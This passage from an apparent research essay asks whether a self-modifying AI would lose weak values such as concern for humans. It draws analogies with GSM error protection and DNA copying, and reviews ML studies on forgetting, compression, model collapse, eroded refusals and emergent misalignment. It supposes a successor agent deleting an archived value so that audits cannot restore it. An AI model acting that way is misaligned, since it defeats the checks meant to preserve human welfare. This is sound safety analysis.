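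That conclusion seems too strong if it is meant to cover every individual system. The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer in all cases, but an agent can accept only rewrites it can analyse. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The theorem also applies only to properties of a program's behaviour, whereas a computer can always check whether two goal files are identical.

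The bigger problem with protecting a weak value is that a cautious agent may refuse a rewrite worth hundreds of times as much to it as the value itself.

### Cheaper proofs

If proofs took few enough resources, the agent would find one worthwhile even for its weakest value. In the earlier example, the resources needed for a proof were worth ten times the expected loss from an error in the wish about humans. If a proof took less than a tenth of those resources, the agent would carry one out for the wish too, which would then be as safe as the digits.

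Proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI is making them faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines.

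A similar change has happened in mathematics. A mathematician received £1 million for a five-year project to produce a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days, and their output would have cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that AI is suited to writing proofs because it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense. A small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model tries again.

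But the checker does not verify that the model has proved the right thing. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified description of Linux and of one kind of processor, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. "Finishes without crashing" has a clear meaning, but to prove that a wish about humans has survived, an agent needs precise definitions of humans, of doing well and of wanting something.

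*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that sells software verification, shows how a bad definition can make a false claim provable. Researchers asked an AI system to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim had no cases in which it could fail, and it became provable. In the same way, the pi agent could prove that its successor will look after every human, under a definition of "human" that nobody meets.

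Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The computer accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Definitions of the digits of pi are much easier to get right, so making proofs easier to produce would probably help the self-modifying agent's main goal before it helped its wish about humans.

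### Archives and audits

An agent may be able to restore a lost value if it has a record of it. Suppose the agent archives its original utility function and compares the current version with it after every hundredth rewrite, and that each audit has a 99% chance of finding and restoring any given missing value. The risks are otherwise the same as before.

| Value | Survives 1,000 rewrites without audits | Present after the tenth audit | Versions that have it, out of every 100 |
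|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 100 |
| Prime numbers | 99% | over 99.99% | 100 |
| Tidy records | 0.004% | 99.4% | 63 |
| Human welfare | practically 0% | 99% | 10 |

The wish about humans now has a 99% chance of being present after any audit, even the thousandth, because the next audit can restore a value that one audit misses. This works only if the agent compares each version with the original. If it compared each version with the last one audited, later audits couldn't restore a missed value, because the version used for comparison would lack it too. The wish would then have a 90% chance of lasting through ten audits and a 37% chance of lasting through a hundred.

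Between audits, the wish to keep people alive would be missing from most versions of the agent, about 90 of every 100. This would matter little if the agent could not affect humans until its last rewrite was over. If it already controlled the world, people could die while the wish was missing, and restoring it later would not undo those deaths.

An audit that covers all values would be worthwhile even though one for the wish alone would not. In the first model, a 99% chance of finding a fault takes effort worth 4.6 millionths of S, more than four times the value of the wish. But after 100 rewrites, the preference for tidy records has a 63% chance of being gone, an expected loss of 63 millionths. Restoring that preference would be enough to justify the last audit, and the agent could restore the wish at the same time.

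The version that carries out the audit will usually have lost the wish, and its own values give it a slight reason not to restore it. It might still want an audit to protect the digits, but it could first delete the entry about humans from the archive. Suppose each version without the wish has a 5% chance of doing this. Once the wish is lost, the entry then has only about a 1% chance of surviving until the next audit.

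So the original agent has to make the audit binding on successors that would no longer choose it. It could put the archive and the auditing program where later versions cannot change them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that a system able to revise its own auditing and rollback procedures may undermine them.

The original agent could also keep a copy of itself running as the auditor. The copy would still have the wish and would want to restore it in any successor that had lost it. But it would have to judge successors far more capable than itself, and *Embedded Agency* doubts that a less capable agent can supervise a more capable one well. A stronger supervisor would need checking too. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding supervisors never solves this, because each one capable enough for the job would also need to be checked.

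*Rollback*, returning to an earlier version, restores everything that version had but discards the improvements made since. If the wish disappeared 90 rewrites ago and each rewrite gained a thousandth of S, rolling back would give up about 9% of S to recover a millionth of it. The agent would much rather put the lost wish into the new version, which is easy if its values are in a file that the new version still reads correctly.

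### A commitment to keep every value

Committing to keep all its values, without weighing each one, isn't worthwhile for the agent if every value still needs a separate check. Checking the wish about humans would still use up more than it saved.

The commitment makes more sense for an agent with many weak values and one check that covers them all. If the agent had 10,000 values with a weight of a millionth each, they would make up 1% of its utility. It would not check any of them separately, but it would be willing to check them together until each had only a 0.01% chance of being lost.

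An agent might also care about keeping its values as an end in itself. If it gave a weight of a thousandth to never losing any of them, it would lose a thousandth of S if even the weakest disappeared, so it would reduce the risk to the wish about humans to 0.1% per rewrite. A faulty rewrite could also remove this preference, but because the preference has a weight of a thousandth, the agent would check it more carefully than it would check the wish alone.

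A commitment to "keep all my values" would not protect a value that had already disappeared, because a version of the AI without that value could satisfy the commitment by keeping its remaining values and never restore the lost one. The commitment would have to refer to the values in the original archive.

### Values inside a trained network

The behaviour of current AI systems based on neural networks comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. These systems have no file that stores their goals, and nobody can generally identify which parameters make up a particular preference.

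A checksum can still protect such a system if a rewrite changes only its written instructions or its tools. The agent can confirm that every parameter is the same, so the network has kept what it learned, although new instructions might change how it behaves. If the rewrite retrains the network, the checksum is useless because the parameters are supposed to change. The agent then has to compare how the old and new networks behave, which means finding situations in which each value makes a difference. It can archive the old network, but it has no simple way to move a single preference from the old network into the new one.

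The agent could try to work out the values in its network and write them down in a file, as Omohundro expected, but it could easily miss a weak one. If the wish about humans affected one decision in a million, it would have only about a 10% chance of showing up in a sample of 100,000 decisions. If the agent left it out of the file, every later copy would lack it too, and the checksums would still match, so they wouldn't reveal the omission.

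## What happens in other systems that ration error-checking?

Mobile phone networks and living cells both make errors when they copy information, and both protect some of that information better than the rest. Their error rates are known well enough to test the claim that errors collect where they do the least harm.

### Speech on a GSM phone

GSM is the digital mobile phone standard that spread around the world in the 1990s. A GSM phone cuts speech into 20-millisecond frames, and the original speech coder describes each frame with 260 bits. LNTwww's *Entire GSM Transmission System*, an online textbook, explains that some of these bits affect sound quality much more than others, so the system divides them into classes by importance, an approach engineers call *unequal error protection*.

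Under the 3GPP standard, *Speech channel at full rate (TCH/FS and TCH/EFS)*, the phone puts the 260 bits in order of importance and calculates three *parity bits*, a very short checksum, from the first 50. It then encodes those 50 bits, the parity bits and the next 132 bits with an error-correcting code that produces two bits for each input bit. Each pair depends on several neighbouring bits, so the receiver can usually work out the original even if a few bits arrive wrong. The phone sends the last 78 bits with no protection.

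With four extra bits to mark the end, the protected part grows to 378 bits and the whole frame to 456. Giving all 260 bits the same error-correcting code would take 534 bits, about 17% more than the channel carries. To protect every bit equally, as a checksum does for the goal file, the designers would have had to use a weaker code for the important bits.

3GPP's *Reference sensitivity* gives the highest error rates a 900 MHz phone can have and still pass its weak-signal test.

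| Bits | Protection | Limit with a steady signal | Limit when moving through a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | Detection and correction | 0.12% of frames discarded | 6.7% of frames discarded |
| Next 132 | Correction only | 0.41% of bits wrong | 0.42% of bits wrong |
| Last 78 | None | 2.4% of bits wrong | 8.3% of bits wrong |

The limits on wrong bits apply only to frames that the phone keeps. A phone may discard up to 1.6 times as many frames if it gets proportionally fewer of the 132 bits wrong. Phones in real calls may do better or worse than these limits.

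In the city test, the unprotected bits are allowed to be wrong about 20 times as often as the 132 bits ranked above them. Going from a steady signal to a city more than triples the limit for the unprotected bits but barely changes it for the 132. A riskier rewrite had the same effect on the pi agent's values, but only because the agent checked the strong ones more. The phone uses the same code everywhere and instead discards far more frames in the city. The parity bits keep a frame's 50 most important bits from being wrong, but those bits are still lost when the phone discards the frame. An agent that rejected a doubtful rewrite would do better, because it would keep all its values and lose only the improvement.

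A later speech coder needed only 244 bits per frame, which left 16 to spare. The phone uses eight for a second checksum on the 65 most important bits, and the other eight to send four otherwise unprotected bits three times each. If each copy had an 8.3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time. The extra capacity therefore improved protection for the most important bits and extended protection to some less important ones, much as the pi agent would start checking weaker values if checking became easier.

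The unprotected bits predictably have the most errors. The more useful evidence is that skilled designers, who had a fixed budget and a good idea of how much each bit mattered, chose to leave 30% of the bits unprotected.

Errors on a GSM phone do not build up, because the phone encodes each 20 milliseconds of speech from the speaker's voice, not from the previous frame. If ten phones in a chain passed on the same frame instead, at the error limits for city reception and ignoring discarded frames, 132 of the protected bits would each still be right 96% of the time. An unprotected bit would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

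### Copying DNA

DNA stores information as a sequence of four chemical letters. Before a cell divides, enzymes called *polymerases* copy the sequence. *Risks at the DNA Replication Fork* (2017) puts the final error rate at one per 1 billion to 10 billion letters. The main polymerases usually pick the right letter. Proofreading then removes wrong letters, which reduces errors by a factor of 10 to 1,000 according to *Fidelity of DNA replication* (2018). A separate repair system fixes most of the rest.

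Cells also have polymerases that copy only short patches, often where the DNA is damaged, and these make many more errors. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch thinks this is because they do so little copying. In *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* (2016), he and six co-authors argued that selection for accuracy is proportional to the number of letters an enzyme copies per generation. They called this the "use it or lose it" hypothesis. The hypothesis also fits the polymerases that replace short temporary pieces during ordinary copying, which are less accurate than the main enzymes. Proofreading and repair, which handle fewer letters than the first stage of copying, also have much higher error rates.

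Error rates for individual enzymes are hard to compare because they depend on the method used to measure them. *Archaeoglobus Fulgidus DNA Polymerase D* reports about one error in 420,000 DNA letters for an enzyme that probably copies a microbe's whole genome. An earlier test of the same kind of enzyme from another microbe gave about one in 1,000, apparently because it left out a necessary correction.

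The differences between whole processes are much too large for such problems to explain. Lynch collected error rates for the bacterium *E. coli* in *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010).

| Process | Error rate | How long an error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying DNA | One in 4 billion letters | Passes to all descendants |
| Copying a gene into RNA | One in 100,000 letters | Until the RNA breaks down |
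| Building a protein from the RNA | One in 1,700 units | Until the protein breaks down |

A cell makes many RNA copies of most genes, so a mistake in one of them does little harm. Lynch saw no obvious reason why the enzymes that make RNA could not be as accurate as those that copy DNA. A simple trade-off between speed and accuracy would not explain the difference in accuracy, because cells copy DNA more than ten times as fast as they make RNA.

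Accuracy also differs between kinds of human cell. Eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them acquire about 0.06 mutations per billion letters at each division. The average for four other types of cell is about 1.02, or 17 times as many. Mutations in these other cells can cause cancer, but children inherit only those in eggs and sperm.

### The drift barrier

Lynch explains these differences with the *drift-barrier hypothesis*. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so gene variants become more common or rarer partly at random, a process called *genetic drift*. Drift is stronger in smaller populations. Biologists measure its strength by the *effective population size*, Nₑ, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random change. Nₑ is usually far below the actual number of individuals. If a variant's advantage is smaller than about 1/Nₑ, luck matters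 more than the advantage, and selection cannot reliably make the variant spread.

Suppose that a polymerase copies n letters per generation and gets a fraction u of them wrong, and that a mutation would prevent a fraction λ of those errors. In a population that reproduces without sex, and where every error is harmful, the advantage of this mutation is λ × n × u. The severity of the errors drops out, because selection takes longer to remove mild ones and they do harm for more generations. Selection can therefore improve the enzyme only until

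u = 1 / (λ × n × Nₑ).

All else being equal, an enzyme that copies a thousandth as many letters as another ends up with a thousand times the error rate. In the first model of checking, a value's chance of loss is inversely proportional to its weight in the same way.

Comparisons between species support the hypothesis. According to Lynch and his co-authors, Nₑ statistically accounts for 86% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in the number of mutations per generation in protein-coding DNA. Species with ten times the Nₑ have about a fifth as many of these mutations, though the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts a tenth. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found that mutation rates per DNA letter are also lower in species with more coding DNA, where inaccurate copying would damage more genes.

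Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own small genomes. In animals, these contain only 13 protein-coding genes and mutate much faster than the main genome, as the hypothesis predicts. But in land plants, mitochondrial genomes mutate about ten times more slowly than the main genome, which Lynch called a remaining puzzle.

Some researchers doubt that drift sets the limit. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) estimated the drift barrier for a range of species and found that every one had a mutation rate well above it. In baker's yeast, the rate was more than 3,000 times as high. This is only partly a problem for Lynch's theory, which predicts how mutation rates change with population size but not their exact level. Changes that make copying worse probably arise more often than changes that improve it, which would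 keep rates above the barrier. Also, if each available improvement prevented only 1% of errors, selection would stop lowering the rate at a level 100 times as high as if a single improvement could prevent them all.

Other factors may be just as important as drift. Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, calculate that genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature could explain more than 90% of the variation between species. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in their review *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* (2026), call the drift barrier the dominant theory but say it leaves much of the variation unexplained. These disputes are about differences between species and leave open whether drift also explains differences between processes in a single cell, where the link between accuracy and the stakes is easier to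 see.

### Other explanations for error-prone enzymes

The polymerases that copy short patches may be inaccurate because they are suited to copying damaged DNA. The review *Error-prone DNA polymerases* (2003) describes some of them as exceptionally good at this and able to restore the original sequence, although they make many mistakes on undamaged DNA. An enzyme that accepts damaged bases might inevitably accept some wrong ones too. Lynch and his co-authors agree that copying damaged DNA is crucial. Both explanations could be true, since cells could keep these enzymes to copy damaged DNA, and the enzymes could be no more accurate because they are rarely used. For the pi agent, the equivalent of damaged DNA would be a value that is hard to check, such as its wish about humans.

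According to the same review, cells sometimes use error-prone polymerases when errors are an advantage. Under stress, a population of bacteria might survive only because one member has a lucky mutation. If selection favours the errors themselves, these enzymes are not evidence about neglect. Lynch and his co-authors accept that extra mutations sometimes save a population, but doubt that selection made the enzymes inaccurate for this purpose, because most extra mutations would be harmful.

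Greater accuracy might also take too much time or energy. This explanation would make cells most like the pi agent, which leaves a weak value unchecked to save resources. But Lafond and colleagues found well-supported examples of such a tradeoff only in viruses that store their genes as RNA. In HIV, for instance, the more accurate versions of one copying enzyme are slower. Lynch and his co-authors note that copying the whole genome generally takes less than 1% of a cell's energy, and proofreading takes only a small part of that.

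If the drift-barrier explanation is right, a cell would save almost nothing by being less accurate, and errors remain because their effects are too small for selection to overcome chance. In that case, the drift barrier is less like the pi agent's rationing and more like a test of overall performance that is too noisy to detect the loss of the wish about humans.

### One repair system for thousands of genes

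How much an enzyme's accuracy matters depends mostly on how many letters it copies, although an enzyme that copies few letters may still copy part of a vital gene. For the pi agent's values, the importance of accurate copying depends on each value's weight, so a closer comparison would be between important and unimportant genes.

Some researchers argued that *E. coli* protects its most heavily used genes from mutation better than its other genes. Lynch and his co-authors replied that direct counts show slightly more mutations in those genes, and that selection would be too weak to protect genes one at a time. An average *E. coli* gene has 951 letters and acquires at most one harmful mutation in about 5 million cell divisions. Bacteria also exchange DNA, which separates a protective variant from the gene it has protected and further reduces the variant's advantage. Even complete protection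 of one gene would then have an advantage well below the drift barrier for this species, which is roughly one in 100 million.

A repair system that covers the whole genome protects thousands of genes at once, so its advantage can be large enough for selection to maintain it. *High Transcriptional Error Rates Vary as a Function of Gene Expression Level* (2019) also distinguishes "global" from "local" solutions, and points out that drift is a bigger obstacle to local ones. The evidence from cells therefore supports the idea that one safeguard could protect an agent's weak values along with its strong ones.

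But genes that are equally protected during copying can still differ in their chance of lasting, because selection afterwards removes mutations that do serious harm and lets through many that reduce the number of offspring by a fraction smaller than about 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. In a species with an Nₑ of 100,000, a mutation that reduces the number of offspring by one part in a million is almost as likely to spread as a harmless one. Genes that a species hardly needs can disappear in this way, and bacteria that live permanently inside other organisms have lost many such genes.

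One of these bacteria, *Buchnera*, has a very small genome and had the highest mutation rate known in any bacterium when Lynch wrote in 2010. He suggested that the small genome helps explain the high rate, because accurate copying brings less benefit when there are fewer genes to protect. An agent would likewise have less to gain from a shared safeguard with each minor value it lost, although the pi agent would have reason enough to have one for the digits alone.

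Unlike errors on a GSM phone, mutations accumulate, and some damage the genes for copying and repair. But as the mutation rate rises, a given improvement in accuracy prevents more harm, and eventually selection can make that improvement spread. Lafond and colleagues describe a laboratory population of *E. coli* in which a faulty gene raised the mutation rate 150-fold. Within about 10,000 generations, two separate changes to another gene had appeared, each halving the rate. The population could recover because poor copying damages everything the DNA encodes. But losing a gene the species barely needs does almost no harm, and a single mutation is unlikely to restore a gene once it is gone.

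Natural selection also cannot preserve a gene for possible later use. The pi agent, by contrast, could predict that a rewrite would endanger its wish about humans and store a copy of that wish first. GSM's engineers could also plan ahead, since they knew which bits would suffer the most errors, but no error in those bits could change what the engineers wanted.

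## Do trained AI models lose minor behaviours first when they are modified?

Developers often retrain neural networks on new tasks, shrink them to run on smaller computers and use their output to train successors. Researchers have measured what the networks lose through these changes. People chose the changes in these experiments, whereas a self-modifying agent would choose its own.

None of the experiments directly tests the argument about weak values, because a trained network has no list of values with a weight beside each one. Researchers can measure how rare something is in the training data, or how much it affects the *training loss* (the error score that training tries to reduce), but neither is the weight of a terminal value. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be one in a million, but refusing them might be among the last things a model's developers would give up. A chatbot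 could also have a faint preference for bulleted lists that affects half of its answers.

### Protecting the parameters that matter most

When a neural network learns a second task, it often forgets the first, because training changes parameters that the first task needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a partial remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*. (The "weight" in this name means a network's parameters and has nothing to do with the weight of a value.) While the network learns the new task, training minimises

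L + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the present value of parameter number i, and θᵢ* is the value it had after the old task. The sum runs over all the parameters. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's output on the old task responds to a small change in that parameter, averaged over the old examples, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important ones.

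Suppose that the new task alone would pull a parameter to a different value, with a spring of stiffness h. The parameter then ends up

h / (h + λ × F)

of the way there. If λ × F is 99 times as large as h, the parameter moves 1% of the way. A parameter with a ten-thousandth of that importance moves 99% of the way. If a behaviour matters in only one old example in a million, the parameters that serve it alone will have very low values of F, so the penalty will hardly protect them. They will stay where they are only if the new task does not pull on them.

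Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried the method on ten Atari games. With ordinary training, the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With the penalty it learned several, though it did not play as well as ten separate networks. In another test, on handwritten digits, they penalised changes to every parameter equally. The network remembered much more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly, so the penalty had to be weaker for some parameters than for others.

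Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the importance estimates by adding noise to the parameters of a network that played a single game. Noise that mostly spared the important parameters did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise limited to changes that, according to the estimates, should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important parameters. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". An agent that relied on similar estimates could leave one of its strong values unprotected by mistake.

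In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested the method on refusals. They trained the language model Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, trained it further on maths problems, film reviews or code, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training method | After maths | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
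| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Replay of stored examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Elastic weight consolidation helped least with maths, and after code training with it, the model solved only 8.5% of coding problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary training. The penalty weighted each parameter by its importance to safety specifically, so the poor results do not come from giving safety a small weight. They may come from the unreliable estimates that Kirkpatrick and colleagues found.

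Replay worked much better. During the new training, the model also trained on stored harmful requests and was penalised more as its outputs moved away from those of the original safe model. For the maths problems, 250 stored examples were enough, one for every 20 problems. Even when a tenth of the new training data was harmful, 50 stored examples kept compliance with harmful requests at 3.5%, compared with 76.7% without them. With replay, the model scored slightly lower on maths and refused more harmless requests that sounded harmful.

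So a behaviour can survive even when very little of the training is devoted to it, as long as somebody knows about it and has examples of it. The developers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to keep. A self-modifying agent could also use replay to preserve a weak value, but it would need to know as much about the value as it would to test it separately.

### What compressed networks forget

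Developers often shrink a network to make it cheaper to run. *Pruning* sets some of its parameters to zero, and *quantisation* stores the parameters with fewer digits. Average scores usually fall only slightly, but some of the individual scores behind them can fall further.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 categories, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. About 50 categories would meet that statistical test by chance, so 637 is strong evidence that the damage was uneven. The 68 categories that met it after 30% pruning are weak evidence. The losses were concentrated in a few categories, while the gains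 were smaller and more spread out.

They then looked at individual images on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. The unpruned network classified only about 40% of these correctly, compared with 77% of all images, so many were difficult for it even before pruning. In a study with 85 people, 44% of a sample of these images required telling very similar things apart, such as a cradle and a bassinet, compared with 9% of other images. One in five of the sampled images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of what the networks lost was not worth keeping. Hooker and colleagues still concluded that pruning harms performance on unusual cases.

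For language models, the most systematic evidence comes from Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, deleted layers and three standard compression methods, and tested them on 16 tasks with short answers. For each task, the share of ability that remained was roughly

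exp(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. The tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a typical correlation of 0.90. The order under compression was similar within each model, with a correlation of 0.875, although one quantisation method gave different orders in different models.

Tasks failed earlier when the undamaged model was less sure of the answer. Wang and Bagci measured how sure it was by the *margin*, the gap between the log-probabilities it gave to the right answer and to the most likely wrong answer. Halving the margin made a task about four times as fragile, so damage that left 90% of the model's ability at one task would leave about 66% at a task with half the margin.

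Models also tended to lose facts with rare answers first. Of the capital cities that a model had answered correctly before, it was most likely to lose those that its training text probably mentioned least often with their countries. But rarity mattered less than the form of the answer. Models kept 17 percentage points more of their ability on the most familiar quarter of facts than on the least familiar quarter, but 42 points more when choosing the answer from a list than when writing it twice. Often the damaged model had kept the fact and only got the required format wrong, so a test could make a model seem to have lost something it still had.

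Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rare facts. Under heavier compression, three models lost a larger share of their accuracy on questions about well-known subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci think this is because Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the fame of the subject instead of the answer, and included facts that the models could not recall before compression. In Wang and Bagci's own data, a country's fame had no consistent effect once they allowed for the fame of its capital. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) also reports that quantised models first lose the facts that the fewest other models can recall, even after allowing for each model's own confidence. The evidence therefore suggests that rare facts are more fragile,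 among facts that a model could recall before compression.

Important abilities such as reasoning can be fragile too. *UniComp* (2026) found that a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests. The format of the tests may explain some of this gap, but Wang and Bagci found that the order they had measured for short answers did not hold reliably for long ones.

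### Refusals in compressed models

Quantisation methods are usually designed to reproduce the original network's calculations as closely as possible. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this goal includes nothing specifically to preserve safety behaviour. The overall error could be small even if the model's responses to a few dangerous requests change a lot.

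In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of six small language models and several levels of precision. In ten of them, measured writing quality changed by at most about two percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a quantised version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by more than eight points. A developer who tested only for quality would probably have approved all ten, just as a rewrite that destroyed the pi agent's wish about humans would pass a gate based on overall performance.

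The damage depended heavily on the method. Versions that stored each parameter with roughly five bits changed refusal rates by less than three points, and seven of the ten bad cases came from two methods. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also cites earlier findings that compression sometimes strengthens refusals by accident. So an overall score can miss a large change in a behaviour, but these results do not show that the change will usually be a loss.

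### Training on a model's own output

When each language model in a series learns only from text written by the one before it, errors build up, a process researchers call *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that rare cases disappear first.

Rare words are the most likely to disappear when each model learns only from text written by the previous one. Suppose a model learns how often each word occurs in a million-word text, then writes a million words at the same rates. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of not occurring in the new text. If it doesn't occur, a successor that learns only from this text will never use it. If each successor repeats the process, the word has an 84% chance of having disappeared after ten generations. The chance is 18% for a word that originally occurred ten times, and about three in 100 million for one that occurred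 100 times.

This is the equivalent of genetic drift. Rare words disappear because their frequencies are closer to zero, just as weak values disappear when errors add or subtract a fixed amount. Nothing in the process works against rare words, and nobody decides how much to protect each one.

The loss depends on throwing away the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse no longer occurs if each generation trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data produced since. In the example, the rare word would always remain in the training text. The original data is like an archive an agent could keep of its original utility function, except that every generation automatically trains on it.

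*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that, for a simplified kind of model, training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally still causes collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. According to *Position* (2025), errors grow without limit when each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, but not when the data accumulates. *Strong Model Collapse* uses "collapse" to mean that a model performs worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, which could still happen when data accumulates.

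Later theory supports the reply, with conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse very quickly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

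These results concern how often things occur, which is different from how much weight a value has. A strong value that matters only in rare emergencies might leave almost no trace in a million pages of a model's ordinary output. A successor trained only on those pages could lose that value but pick up a weak stylistic preference that appears on every page.

### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. They suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test this.

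In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets. They mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. After fine-tuning, 84 of the versions complied with harmful requests at least ten percentage points more often than before, and one rose from 24% to 92%. After brief training on everyday instructions, Llama 3.1 8B began planning a bank robbery when asked to help with one. After the same amount of training on maths problems instead, it still refused.

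Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the model began its answer, however, the gap between the two kinds had shrunk, typically to 38% of its original size in the versions that refused less and to 87% in the others.

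So the fine-tuned models still had the information that a request was harmful, but it affected their behaviour less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the part of the network that turns this information into a refusal, and that this is why refusals are often recoverable. For the pi agent, this would be like keeping the entry about humans in its goal file but no longer basing its decisions on that entry. A later version or an outside engineer could repair this fault more easily than a missing entry, but until then humans would be no better off than if the entry were missing.

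There are at least two theories of why refusals are so easy to disturb. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises one by Ji and colleagues, who think that each body of training data influences the model in proportion to its size. Developers teach refusals with far less data than they use for initial training, so further training lets the model move back towards its earlier behaviour. This is close to the argument about weak values, with the amount of data in place of the weight. But the same theory holds that models with more safety training revert faster, because they have moved further from where they started. If an agent's values behaved like this, strengthening a value would not necessarily make it less likely to be lost.

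Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They think that even small changes to a model's parameters in a few directions badly damage its refusals. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task first changes the parameters in other directions, so a check at the start finds nothing wrong, but the changes then curve towards the sensitive directions. Under their assumptions, the damage at first grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, a rate at which doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16.

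Cao and colleagues' measurements do not fit this fourth-power pattern well. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points, nine of them in the first eighth of training. Under a fourth-power law, only about one part in 4,000 of the harm would have appeared by then. This does not refute the theory, which covers only the early part of training and measures harm differently. If the theory is right, though, refusals and weak values are fragile for nearly opposite reasons. Elastic weight consolidation would rate the parameter changes that damage refusals as very important, whereas an agent's weak values are vulnerable because they seem unimportant.

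### When many traits change together

In the model of the pi agent, the loss of each value is a separate event. But in a trained network, one change can affect many traits at once. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to about 41%. Its score on a separate honesty test also fell from 56% to 46%, although nobody had trained it to be dishonest.

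The traits may change together because they depend partly on the same internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that were associated with misalignment. Ordinary narrow fine-tuning made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When the researchers blocked those directions throughout training, none of its answers were misaligned, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding activity along those directions also made the original model misaligned without any training.

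If an agent's values are linked in this way, it might not lose a weak value first. It would repair the damage to protect its stronger values, as it would repair a fault in a shared goal language.

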